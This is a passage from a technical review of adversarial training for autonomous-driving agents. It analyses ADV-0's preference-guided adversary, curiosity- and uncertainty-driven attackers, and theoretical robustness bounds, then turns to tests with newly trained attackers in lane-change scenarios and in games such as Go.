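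The temperature study is hard to interpret without knowing whether the returns were scaled. The paper describes 0.1 as a moderate setting and 5 as close to random choice, which fits scaled returns. If the returns were raw, 0.1 would be almost the same as always picking the worst case, and its advantage over temperatures near zero would need another explanation, such as chance differences between training runs. The code is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the experiments used scaled or raw returns.

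### How well the estimate ranks attacks

If the estimate often ranked attacks wrongly, the generator would learn to produce weak ones. To check the rankings, the researchers simulated all 32 candidate attacks in each of 20 held-out scenes, at four stages of training in each of five runs, or 12,800 drives in total. The estimate correctly ordered 80% of the pairs whose true returns differed by more than 5 points. It picked the most damaging candidate 61% of the time, and the agent's return under the attack it picked was on average 2.3 points higher than under the most damaging one.

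More accurate rankings would not help the agent much. When the generator learned from true simulated returns instead of estimates, the agents' average crash rate fell only from 24.0% to 23.7%. Adding 10% noise to the estimates raised the rate to 24.3%.

Removing pairs with similar returns seems to matter more. With no minimum difference in return, the number of usable pairs rose from about 4 to 7.6, but the crash rate rose to 25.5%, almost the same as the 25.8% for agents trained against a fixed generator. The paper doesn't report variation between runs for these comparisons, so differences of about a percentage point may be due to chance.

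### Evidence that the attacks become more varied

Retraining the generator changes the attacks. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares a retrained generator with the original traffic model, both of which select attacks by estimated return.

| Measure | Original traffic model | Retrained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks with a critically short time to collision | 54% | 69% |
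| Share of attacks in rare movement groups | 14% | 25% |
| Crash rate of the agent under attack | 36.3% | 40.7% |

The attacks also had a wider range of probabilities under the traffic model than *CAT*'s did. They became less probable as training went on, as one would expect if the adversary turned to less common kinds of driving to exploit the agent's remaining weaknesses.

However, a larger share of rare movements is weak evidence of variety, because an adversary that made the same odd U-turn in every scene could score 100%. A better measure would count how often attacks fall into each movement group, which would distinguish an adversary with several rare attacks from one that repeats a single rare attack.

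The paper also examines how the agent fails. In the 12,800 simulated drives, it compares four ways of choosing among the same 32 candidates.

| How the attack is chosen | Agent's return | Crashes | Failures without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.2 | 31% | 7% |
| By predicted collisions only | 34.6 | 57% | 8% |
| By estimated return | 29.9 | 51% | 21% |
| By true return, from simulation | 27.6 | 54% | 23% |

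Choosing by estimated return more than doubled the failures without a crash, such as stalling or leaving the route, even though only collisions can change the estimate. A likely reason is that choosing this way favours early collisions. A real agent can react to an early threat by stopping or swerving off its route, so it avoids the collision but loses most of the reward for progress.

This result supports choosing attacks by return, but it doesn't show that the generator needs retraining, because a frozen generator could choose attacks the same way. Choosing by return also accounts for most of the adversary's strength. Against an agent trained on log replay, attacks chosen by their probability in ordinary traffic caused crashes in 12.5% of scenes. Choosing by estimated return raised this to 36.3%, and retraining the generator added only about four percentage points more.

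### Evidence that the agent becomes more robust

In the most direct comparison of agents with and without IPL, each agent faces both the frozen and the retrained adversary. The figures are mean returns over six learning algorithms.

| Agent's training | Return against the frozen adversary | Return against the retrained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Against the frozen adversary | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Against the retrained adversary (IPL) | 44.6 | 43.5 |

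Both agents do worse against the retrained adversary. The agent trained with IPL does better against each adversary and loses 1.1 points when the opponent changes, compared with 2.0 for the other agent. This difference in losses is no larger than the typical variation between runs. Only the agent trained with IPL has practised against adversaries of the stronger kind. The comparison shows that IPL produces a stronger agent, but it is not a test against an adversary that is new to both.

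#### Retraining once or throughout

One experiment comes closer to testing whether the adversary has to keep learning. The researchers used one learning algorithm, TD3, and five kinds of training traffic. For the "retrained once" traffic, they built preference pairs with the initial agent, trained the generator as much as in ADV-0, and then froze it for the agent's million training steps.

| Training traffic | Crash rate | Route completion | Return |
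|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 34.4% | 67.2% | 42.7 |
| Original traffic model, frozen | 31.4% | 69.0% | 44.4 |
| Retrained once, then frozen | 37.8% | 71.8% | 43.1 |
| Learned from demonstrations and preferences, updated throughout | 29.1% | 70.7% | 45.5 |
| IPL, updated throughout | 25.5% | 74.3% | 48.6 |

The agent that faced the once-retrained adversary crashed more often than one trained without an adversary, but it covered more of its route than the log-replay agent and earned a slightly higher return. It seems to have learned to keep moving even though this led to more crashes. Continuing to update the adversary lowered the crash rate by 12.3 points compared with retraining it once. Both methods that kept updating the adversary had lower crash rates and higher returns than all the others.

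This is the best evidence that an adversary should keep learning, although it has two weaknesses. The generator that was retrained once learned from the initial agent's failures. If that agent could barely steer, almost any attack would have beaten it, and the generator would have learned little from the preference pairs. Its poor result might then be due to freezing it too early rather than to freezing it at all. A generator frozen halfway through the agent's training would be a fairer comparison.

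The other weakness is the choice of TD3, for which IPL happens to have its largest effect.

#### The gain for each algorithm

Across all six algorithms and five test environments, IPL lowered the average crash rate from 25.8% to 24.0%. PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag are versions of PPO and SAC that are also trained to keep safety violations below a limit. GRPO scores each drive relative to others from the same starting point.

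| Learning algorithm | Crash rate, frozen adversary | Crash rate, IPL | Fall in crash rate (points) | Rise in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.7% | 23.5% | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| PPO | 25.4% | 24.8% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lag | 25.3% | 23.6% | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| SAC | 24.3% | 22.5% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| SAC-Lag | 24.8% | 23.9% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| TD3 | 31.4% | 25.5% | 5.9 | 4.2 |

TD3 accounts for just over half of the total fall in crashes. The average fall across the other five algorithms is 1.0 point, while repeated runs of the same method typically differ by two or three points. TD3's gain is also large partly because the TD3 agents trained against the frozen version of ADV-0 did poorly. They crashed more often than those trained with CAT, 31.4% compared with 28.1%, and their results varied by about six points between runs. With the other five algorithms, training against the frozen version led to fewer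 crashes than training with CAT.

IPL probably still has a real effect. The crash rate fell for all six algorithms, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if IPL made no difference. Returns also rose for all six, and TD3 accounts for only about a fifth of that gain.

SAGE is a stricter test because no agent in the comparison had trained against it. In SAGE's scenes, IPL raised returns by 3.0 points but lowered the crash rate by only 0.7 points, from 27.0% to 26.3%. All of the reduction in crashes came from TD3. With the other five algorithms, IPL raised the crash rate by about half a point on average. The hand-written adversary was also new to agents trained with either version of ADV-0. Against it, IPL lowered the crash rate by 2.2 points, or by 1.1 points if TD3 is excluded.

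#### Fine-tuning motion planners

ADV-0 can also train motion planners, which output a future path for a separate controller to follow. PlanTF and SMART are two such planners that first learned by imitating recorded drivers. Fine-tuning them against an adversary that kept learning reduced PlanTF's average crash rate from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both crash rates also fell by about ten percentage points in SAGE's scenes.

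These gains are much larger than those for reinforcement-learning agents, but they are measured against original planners that had never trained by trial and error. The fine-tuning also directly penalised planned paths that would lead to a collision. No planner was fine-tuned in ordinary traffic or against a frozen adversary, so it is unclear how much the evolving adversary contributed.

### Whether variety is the cause

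IPL changes several things at once, and any of them could explain the better agents. The attacks become stronger and rarer, and they adapt to the current agent's weaknesses. IPL also needs more computation, taking 5.9 hours for a million training steps compared with 4.5 hours with a frozen generator. The frozen version could have completed about 1.3 million steps in that time, but the paper does not compare the two methods with equal training time. None of the five IPL runs collapsed when the researchers extended them to two million steps.

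The adversary's objective also matters. In one variant, the generator learned from preferences based only on collisions. Combining that variant's result with earlier ones gives a rough two-by-two comparison of crash rates.

| What the attacks aim at | Frozen generator | Retrained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 27.9% (*CAT*) | 27.0% |
| Lower return | 25.8% | 24.0% |

Changing the objective lowered the crash rate by two to three percentage points, and retraining the generator lowered it by one to two. Agents whose adversary was retrained on collisions still crashed more often than those whose frozen adversary targeted the agent's return. The comparison is rough because *CAT* also selects paths differently, and all the differences are within or close to the variation between runs. Still, it suggests that a better objective improves an adversary more than continued learning does.

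An experiment could isolate the effect of variety with three groups of agents.

- The first group trains with IPL as usual, while the experimenter records every attack.
- The second group starts from scratch and faces those same attacks in shuffled order. It gets the same variety, but the attacks no longer follow its own weaknesses. ADV-0 makes this easy, because it fixes each attack path before the episode begins.
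- The third group trains with IPL, but its adversary may use only one type of movement, such as cutting in. The experimenter adjusts the attacks until they lower a reference agent's return by as much as the first group's attacks do.

All three groups would train for the same number of steps and then face the same unseen adversaries. If variety protects an agent, the first two groups should do about equally well and beat the third. If it matters more that the attacks follow the agent's weaknesses, the first group should beat the second, and the third might do well despite its narrow range of attacks.

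### Searching by curiosity or uncertainty

ADV-0 looks for attacks that lower the agent's return. Two other systems, *VCAT* and UncArms, search for unfamiliar or confusing situations. In *VCAT*, Cai and colleagues give the attacker a bonus for novelty. UncArms is a form of self-play that Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues present in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026).

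| System | Search signal | When the attacker learns | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | Low estimated return for the agent | Throughout the agent's training | 100 held-out scenes with log replay or one of four adversaries |
| *VCAT* | Poor prospects for the agent, plus novelty | Before the agent's retraining | Three two-car junction scenarios |
| UncArms | Growing uncertainty in nearby cars | Alongside the cars that it challenges | Held-out Waymo scenes and two other datasets, without a separate adversary |

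#### A curious attacker

To guide the attacker before it has caused any crashes, Cai and colleagues train a network to estimate the driving agent's expected return from the current situation. The attacker then tries to maximise

$$V_{\text{attacker}}(s)-V_{\text{agent}}(s)$$

where the two terms are the expected future rewards of the attacker and the agent in state $s$. If the attacker closes the agent's gap at a junction, the estimate for the agent can fall well before the cars touch. The attacker does not need access to the agent's real reward. It uses a guess that gives the agent credit for reaching its goal and penalises collisions and harsh acceleration.

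The novelty bonus uses the same network. A state counts as new if its representation in the network's last hidden layer is unfamiliar. That layer summarises what matters for the agent's prospects, so the attacker should get only a small bonus for finding, say, a new position far from the agent that makes no difference to it.

Cai and colleagues train the attacker against a frozen agent, freeze the attacker, and then retrain the agent. They report that this led to markedly fewer crashes than conventional training or training with other reinforcement-learning attackers. Curiosity can help the attacker learn a wider range of attacks before it is frozen, but it cannot reveal weaknesses that the agent develops during retraining. The novelty bonus also depends on what is new to the attacker, so a manoeuvre that the attacker has practised many times earns little bonus, even if the agent has become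 vulnerable to it again.

#### Cars that make one another uncertain

In UncArms, a single network drives all 32 cars in a scene. In each episode, half of the cars are ordinary drivers and the other half are *probing* drivers, which earn an extra reward for making their neighbours uncertain. An input to the network specifies each car's role. At test time, every car the network controls is an ordinary driver.

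To measure a car's uncertainty, Marvi and colleagues run its network five times on the same input, with random parts of the network switched off each time. The uncertainty is

$$U=\mathrm{sd}(V_1,\dots,V_5)+\left(H(\bar\pi)-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}H(\pi_k)\right)$$

where

- $V_k$ is the expected return according to run $k$, and $\mathrm{sd}$ is the standard deviation;
- $\pi_k$ gives the action probabilities from run $k$, and $\bar\pi$ is their average;
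- $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many actions.

The second term measures disagreement between the runs. It is zero if all five give braking and swerving equal chances, because their probabilities are the same. It is high if some runs strongly favour braking and others strongly favour swerving.

A probing car earns the average *change* in uncertainty among its three nearest neighbours:

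$$r_t=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(U_j(t)-U_j(t-1)\right)$$

If one neighbour's uncertainty rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the other two stay the same, the probing car earns 0.1. Rewarding the level of uncertainty instead would encourage the probing car to stay near cars whose uncertainty is already high. As the ordinary drivers get used to one kind of interference, it stops making them uncertain, so the probing drivers have to find another kind to keep earning reward.

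The signal identifies difficult situations. Across 113,000 drives by individual cars, 1.0% of the least uncertain tenth ended in a collision, an exit from the road or an unfinished route, compared with 15.0% of the most uncertain tenth. But the signal may miss the kind of weakness that matters most after narrow adversarial training. An agent that has learned to always escape to the right may be quite certain of that choice even when an unfamiliar attacker is waiting there.

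Training took 1.5 billion steps and about nine hours on one graphics card. The first half had no probing reward, so that all the cars could learn to drive first. The comparison agent trained by ordinary self-play for the same number of steps.

| Test data | Score, ordinary self-play | Score, UncArms | Collision rate, ordinary self-play | Collision rate, UncArms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
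| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

Marvi and colleagues emphasise the score, which they define as the share of drives that reach the goal without a collision. The collision rates do not fit this definition, because if 9.53% of nuPlan drives involved a collision, the score could be at most 90.47%. The two columns must therefore count collisions differently. UncArms seems to reach more goals on unfamiliar roads, but it did not clearly reduce collisions on the two new datasets, and it had more collisions on Waymo.

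Marvi and colleagues attribute the better transfer to more varied behaviour. They divided the range of the network's internal states into 8,000 cells, of which UncArms visited 35.7% during testing and the comparison agent 19.3%. These are states of the driving network, so they measure the variety of attacks only indirectly. The comparison agent also trained without the random switching-off, which could affect how many cells it visited. An agent trained with the switching-off but without probing scored lower on Waymo, at 98.50%, but Marvi and colleagues do not report how many cells that agent visited.

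In the nuPlan and Argoverse 2 tests, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so the agent faced new roads but no adversaries. UncArms allows a harder test, because the same network can drive in the probing role. Filling the test scenes with probing cars would show how well the ordinary self-play agent copes with adversaries it has never met. A fair test of the UncArms agent would need attackers from a separate training run or with a different search signal.

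## What theory guarantees against unseen adversaries

An agent at an exact equilibrium of the max-min game has a guaranteed minimum return against every permitted adversary, including those it has never met. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, $\pi^*$ for the agent and $G^*$ for the adversary, from which neither side can gain by changing alone:

$$J(\pi,G^*)\;\le\;J(\pi^*,G^*)\;\le\;J(\pi^*,G)$$

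This holds for every agent policy $\pi$ and every permitted adversary $G$, where $J$ is the agent's expected return. The middle term is the *value* of the game. The right-hand inequality guarantees that the agent's expected return is at least that value.

In the earlier game of cut-ins and tailgating, the equilibrium agent brakes with probability 5/12 and crashes 22.5% of the time. If a new adversary tailgates in nine episodes out of ten, the crash rate is still 22.5%. But suppose the adversary uses a third attack, stopping dead in front of the agent, against which braking fails 60% of the time and swerving fails 20%. The same agent then crashes in 36.7% of episodes. The 22.5% guarantee doesn't cover this attack because the original game didn't include it.

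An equilibrium also has to exist. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* gives the standard existence result, which requires finite numbers of states and actions. Positions and steering angles are continuous, so proofs about driving need further conditions.

### A minimum that drops with distance from ordinary traffic

ADV-0 has no fixed list of permitted attacks, only the charge of $\tau$ per unit of KL divergence from the traffic prior $G_0$. In its idealised game, the agent maximises, and the adversary minimises,

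$$J(\pi,G)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\Vert\,G_0)$$

Take the simplest case, in which the adversary chooses one path before the episode starts. Let $v$ be the value of this game. At equilibrium, no adversary can push the whole expression below $v$, and moving the KL term to the other side gives

$$J(\pi^*,G)\;\ge\;v-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\Vert\,G_0)$$

The inequality holds for any $G$, whether or not the agent trained against it. The guaranteed return drops steadily as the adversary moves away from ordinary traffic.

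In an invented example, ordinary drivers stay in their lane 90% of the time, merge 9% of the time and swerve 1% of the time. The equilibrium agent earns 70 points when they stay in their lane, 50 when they merge and 20 when they swerve. For a given agent, the worst case of the regularised game has the closed form $-\tau\log\sum_Y G_0(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$. With $\tau=10$, this is 58.9 for the equilibrium agent.

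| Unseen adversary | KL from ordinary traffic | Guaranteed return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives like ordinary traffic | 0 | 58.9 | 67.7 |
| Stays in lane or swerves, half the time each | 1.66 | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| Always merges | 2.41 | 34.8 | 50.0 |
| Always swerves | 4.61 | 12.8 | 20.0 |

With $\tau=0.1$, the value would be only 20.5, but constant swerving would lower the guarantee by less than half a point. A low temperature therefore gives a minimum close to the agent's return against the worst path in the traffic model.

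If training stops short of equilibrium, the agent still has a minimum of this kind, but it is unknown. For example, if the training adversary has learned only the merge, the agent's return plus the KL penalty is 50 + 24.1 = 74.1. An experimenter who mistook this for the value of the game would expect the agent to get at least 28 points against constant swerving, but it gets only 20.

The guarantee is also useless for behaviour that the traffic model practically rules out, because the KL divergence becomes very large, or infinite if the probability is zero. Training is unlikely to cover such behaviour either. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) points out that in games of this type, the best response also gives negligible probability to an action that the reference policy hardly ever takes, whatever the action's estimated value. A car reversing along a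 motorway could be an example.

Penalising changes in the agent's own policy gives a different kind of protection. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that training with this penalty is equivalent to playing against an imagined opponent who can alter the rewards within limits. The result covers errors in the reward function but not another car cutting in.

### ADV-0's convergence theorem

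By Theorem 3.1 in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the idealised updates converge to the equilibrium of the regularised game. The proof gives every state a provisional value, then updates all the values at once. Each new value is the reward for the agent's best action plus the discounted value of what follows, given the adversary's best reply.

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 70 points falls below one point within 423 rounds. All starting values therefore lead to the same answer, as long as each round is exact for every state.

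The update rule also lets the adversary see the agent's action before responding, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. In the game of cut-ins and tailgating, the adversary could cut in whenever the agent was about to swerve, and the agent's best worst case would be 35% instead of 22.5%. The resulting guarantee still holds against adversaries that know less, but it is weaker than necessary.

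The paper's appendix acknowledges several differences between this game and the working algorithm:

- The idealised agent's objective includes the KL charge that the adversary pays. The real agent trains on driving rewards alone.
- The ideal adversary weighs every possible path. The real one chooses among 32 candidates, which come from the current generator and not from the frozen traffic model.
- The theory uses true returns, while the algorithm uses estimates. The appendix argues that the estimates only need to rank attacks correctly.

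The appendix doesn't discuss one consequence of the second difference. If the generator had learned the ideal distribution perfectly, its candidates would already be weighted towards damaging paths by the factor $e^{-J/\tau}$. ADV-0 then applies the same factor again when it picks one, so the agent would face attacks as harsh as those at half the intended temperature.

Theorem 3.1 also requires the adversary to find an exact best response and the agent to make an exact improvement in every round. ADV-0 takes a limited number of gradient steps for each, and the theorem gives no estimate of how far from equilibrium this leaves the two.

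### When taking turns makes things worse

Inexact turn-taking can fail badly even in a very simple system. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear-quadratic games, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and costs grow with the squares of these quantities. In their one-dimensional example,

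$$x_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)\,x_t$$

The variable $x$ can represent a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The agent sets $K$, the adversary sets $L$, and the car returns to the centre only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is at about $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$, where the bracket is 0.36.

Zhang, Hu and Başar started the agent at $K=-4.6$ with no adversary. The bracket is then 0.63, so the agent seems competent. But when the adversary began to learn, it kept raising $L$. Once $L$ passes about 2.47, the bracket exceeds 1 and the deviation grows without limit, so the adversary has no finite best response to this agent.

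A better starting point did not prevent instability either. At $K=-6.6$, the agent can withstand its worst adversary, which settled at $L=-2.56$. But when the agent then trained against this fixed adversary, it moved straight into the unstable region. This happened because the cost formula penalises the adversary's effort and rewards the agent by the same amount, so against an adversary that never adapts, the agent gains by steering weakly and letting the deviation grow.

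Zhang, Hu and Başar also proved that training converges if the agent starts from a policy that can withstand its worst adversary, takes small steps, and faces a newly computed best response after each one. The error shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of agent updates. In simulations, shorter adversary training often worked too, provided that the agent started from a suitable policy. They also developed a way to repair a poor starting policy, after which the agent that began at $K=-4.6$ converged quickly.

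These results don't transfer directly to driving. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper (2020), one reviewer objected that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. Collisions are highly nonlinear. The instability is more informative than the convergence proof, since a method that fails in one dimension has no general guarantee in traffic. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, likewise warn that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and that too strong an adversary can make the agent less robust.

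### From adversarial training to real traffic

ADV-0's Theorem 3.2 deals with a different question, namely how an agent trained against an adversary will do in real traffic:

$$J(\pi,\text{real})\;\ge\;J(\pi,G)-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(G\,\Vert\,G_0)\right]}$$

$V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of any state's value, and the average is over scenes. The proof has three steps.

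1. The same agent drives in two kinds of traffic. The difference between its returns equals a discounted sum, over all steps, of the differences in the expected value of the next state. This is a version of the *simulation lemma*.
2. Each of those differences is at most $2V_{\max}$ times the *total variation* between the two distributions of traffic, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Adding up the steps contributes the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.
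3. *Pinsker's inequality* states that total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which turns the limit into one that uses the KL divergence.

For the table's adversary that either stays in lane or swerves, the total variation distance from ordinary traffic is 0.49, while Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.91.

The proof replaces real traffic with the traffic prior, assuming that the prior is a close approximation. A related requirement is that real events stay within the range of the traffic model, which the appendix calls a strong assumption. The appendix also extends the result to any traffic near the prior, including rare dangerous events, but the printed formula lacks the second penalty needed for the distance between that traffic and the prior. With $\gamma=0.99$, a total variation of only 0.01 would add a penalty of almost $2V_{\max}$.

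The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against SAGE or any other unseen adversary. It doesn't show that adversarial training is useful either. If the prior matched real traffic exactly, setting $G=G_0$ would remove the penalty, and the agent's return in simulated ordinary traffic would equal its return on the road.

### The size of the penalty

The paper reports a "KL drift" of 0.27 for ADV-0 after two million training steps. Putting this into the formula with $\gamma=0.99$ gives

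$$\frac{\sqrt2\times0.99}{0.01}\times\sqrt{0.27}\times V_{\max}\approx 73\,V_{\max}$$

If $V_{\max}$ is 100 points, about twice the average return of ADV-0's agents, the penalty is about 7,300 points. Since no return can fall below $-V_{\max}$, the bound gives no information.

The paper gives 0.99 as the discount factor for scoring planned paths, which is also a common choice for training agents. The conclusion hardly depends on this value. At 0.9, the penalty is still 6.6 times $V_{\max}$, and it falls below $V_{\max}$ only when the discount factor is under about 0.58, where a reward half a second away counts for just 6% as much as an immediate one.

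The drift figure is more doubtful, because the table that reports it does not define it and lists 0.18 for ADV-0 with a frozen generator and 0.11 for *CAT*. A generator that never changes has zero KL divergence from its starting point, so the drift is probably some other quantity, and 73 is only an illustration. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty would fall below $V_{\max}$ only if the true divergence were under about 0.00005.

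The original simulation lemma gives a loose bound, which becomes vacuous at the high discount factors common in reinforcement learning, according to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

ADV-0's design allows a much tighter bound because the adversary picks one path before each episode, so the differences do not build up from step to step. Expected return then changes by at most the total variation times the range of possible returns. With a divergence of 0.27 and returns between −10 and 90, it can fall by at most 37 points. ADV-0's agents average 43.5 points against the retrained adversary, so the bound would guarantee an average of about 7 points in ordinary traffic.

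Even this weak guarantee depends on the generator's raw output, whereas the agent faces attacks that ADV-0 has selected for the damage they cause. If the 32 candidates were independent samples and the adversary always chose the worst, selection alone would make the KL divergence of the attacks from the generator's output about 2.5. Pinsker's inequality would then give an upper limit above 1 for the total variation, which is no restriction because total variation can never exceed 1.

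### A safety certificate or a guide to design

The appendix to *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* goes further and presents Theorem B.8 as a worst-case safety certificate. If an agent's expected total cost against the adversary is at most $\delta$, its expected cost in real traffic is at most

$$\delta+\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(G\,\Vert\,G_0)\right]}$$

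where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, here 1. With the same inputs as before, the second term is about 7,300 violations. An agent that committed a violation at every step for ever would have a discounted total of only 100. The starting point is not reassuring either, since ADV-0's agents average about 0.6 violations per episode against its adversary.

A certificate would need an upper bound that can be computed for a particular trained agent and is low enough to rule out some outcomes. Computing the bound in Theorem B.8 requires the distance between real traffic and a traffic model, which nobody has measured, and the bound is too high to rule out any outcome. Elsewhere, the appendix makes a more cautious claim, describing the training method as a tractable substitute for improving the lower bound, not as direct optimisation of it.

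The theory is more useful as a guide to design. The regularised game gives a principled reason to aim attacks at the agent's whole return and to penalise the adversary for strange behaviour. The linear-quadratic results suggest starting with an agent that already copes with some interference, then giving the adversary time to respond to each small improvement in the agent. SAGE's gradual schedule follows the first part of this advice, although Nie and colleagues justified it on practical grounds.

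The theory also gives researchers a reason to report how far each unseen adversary is from the traffic prior, alongside the crash rate. The equilibrium inequality only limits how fast the return can fall with that distance, so a distant adversary need not be dangerous. The hand-written adversary ignores the traffic model altogether, yet ADV-0's agents crash in 21.7% of its scenes, compared with 27.1% for *CAT*'s agents. The theorems did not predict this experimental result.

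## Newly trained attackers and rare events from real traffic

Most of the driving experiments described above test agents in ordinary traffic or against existing adversaries. Such tests can suggest that an agent has specialised in one opponent, but none of those adversaries learned to exploit the finished agent, and none of the attacks happened on a real road. Two further tests address these gaps. One trains new attackers against the finished agent, and the other replays rare events from recorded traffic.

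### Training new attackers

An attacker that trains against a frozen agent faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because its opponent no longer changes. A sound version of the test has five steps:

1. Freeze the agent and a comparison agent, such as the same agent before adversarial training. Use the same attack procedure on both.
2. Fix the attackers' controls and training budget before looking at any results. The budget should be large enough for the attackers' success rates to stop rising.
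3. Train several attackers from different random starts, using at least two learning algorithms. Start some of them from the weights of the old adversary.
4. Pick the most damaging attacker on one set of scenes and measure its crash rate on another.
5. Report the result for every attacker, including the worst and the mean, and count failures without a crash separately.

The mean crash rate can hide a serious weakness. If five attackers cause crashes in 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 61% of episodes, the mean is 15%, but a determined opponent would use the fifth attack every time.

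Step 4 needs fresh scenes because the worst of several noisy results is partly due to chance. If ten attackers each have a true crash rate of 20% and each is tested on 100 scenes, the highest measured rate will typically be about 26%.

Attackers are hard to train in recorded traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that standard reinforcement-learning adversaries trained from scratch failed to converge in preliminary experiments. A practical alternative is to retrain ADV-0's traffic model against the frozen agent. Retraining it during a normal run added about 1.4 hours, so five new attackers with the same amount of training might take about seven hours. None of ADV-0's five test environments includes an attacker retrained against the frozen agent.

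### When no attacker succeeds

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search proves much less. Suppose each training run has a probability $p$ of finding a certain weakness. The probability that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each run finds the weakness with probability $p=0.2$, the chance that all runs miss it is 33% for five runs and about 1% for 20. If all $n$ runs have failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 45% for five runs and 3% for 100.

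Even 100 failures are evidence about only one attack procedure. A different algorithm, a larger budget or a second attacking car might succeed. The attackers may also have failed because their reward gave them too little to learn from. One check is to run the same procedure against an agent with a known weakness. If the attackers can't find that weakness either, their failure against the new agent is very little evidence that it is robust.

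An agent can also avoid crashes by driving in an undesirable way. One agent in *ARC* did not crash against any of its five new attackers because it stayed hundreds of metres behind the car in front.

### One hundred attackers in a lane change

*Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of this kind with many attackers. In the CARLA simulator, a car has to move into the lane on its left within 30 seconds and 300 metres. Each attacker controls the throttle and brakes, but not the steering, of three other cars, one ahead in the same lane and two in the left lane.

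Chen and colleagues tested two lane-changing systems and trained 100 attackers against each. One system follows hand-written rules about how large a gap it needs. The other learned when to start a lane change through reinforcement learning, and it leaves steering and speed to conventional software.

The attacker's reward is

$$r_{\text{attacker}}=-r_{\text{car}}+\beta\,r_{\text{rule}}$$

The car's own reward $r_{\text{car}}$ is 100 for completing the lane change, −50 for a collision, and otherwise a tenth of its speed. The rule term $r_{\text{rule}}$ is −50 when an attacking car breaks a traffic law and 0 otherwise. The factor $\beta$, normally 1, scales this penalty.

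In ordinary traffic, both systems completed more than 99% of their lane changes. Under attack, the learned system crashed in 90.6% of runs. The rule-based system completed only 7.1% of its lane changes, but in most of the other runs the attackers boxed it in without causing a crash. The rule-based system therefore crashed far less often under attack, but neither system completed many lane changes.

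To get a variety of attacks, Chen and colleagues switched off the random exploration that normally helps a learner find other tactics after its first success. Each attacker therefore settled quickly on a tactic close to its random starting point. They also stopped training an attacker once its reward passed a set level. Both choices favour variety over strength. The 90.6% is an average over the attackers, so the most effective attacker must have done at least as well as the average.

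A hundred attackers may still share only a few tactics. Chen and colleagues therefore grouped the traffic situations that the attackers produced by similarity, using an algorithm that determines the number of groups automatically. Most groups of attacks on the rule-based system involved blocking. The learned system sometimes drove into the cars ahead and sometimes stopped even though it had a safe gap.

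The learned system had trained only in ordinary traffic, and Chen and colleagues did not retrain it. Their experiment therefore shows how vulnerable an undefended agent can be, but not whether adversarial training would have protected it.

### Retrained agents in games

Apart from *ARC*, the clearest evidence about retrained agents and new attackers comes from games. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), two simulated humanoids compete. One attacker won 87% of its games by making its opponent fall over without touching it. After the opponent retrained against this attacker, the attacker won only about 10%.

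The researchers then trained new attackers against the retrained opponents. These attackers won at least as often as the first one, but they used a different tactic, lying flat on the ground and tripping the opponent. Testing against the old attacker alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

Retraining also made the opponent worse at normal play. A version trained only against the attacker could no longer deal with a normal player. Training another version against both helped, but a normal player still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% before the retraining.

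Even very strong Go programs have had similar trouble. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, which plays better than any human. The attack exploits KataGo's poor handling of stones that form a closed ring. One of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers added positions from such games to its training, and later versions defended well against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that these versions were still vulnerable to new attackers. Researchers fine-tuned the original attacker until it won 47% of its games against one retrained version. A new attacker won 91% of games against a later version, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training and searched 512 positions per move. This attacker used an unrelated trick that makes KataGo repeatedly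 give away two stones. The trick works less well when KataGo searches many more positions.

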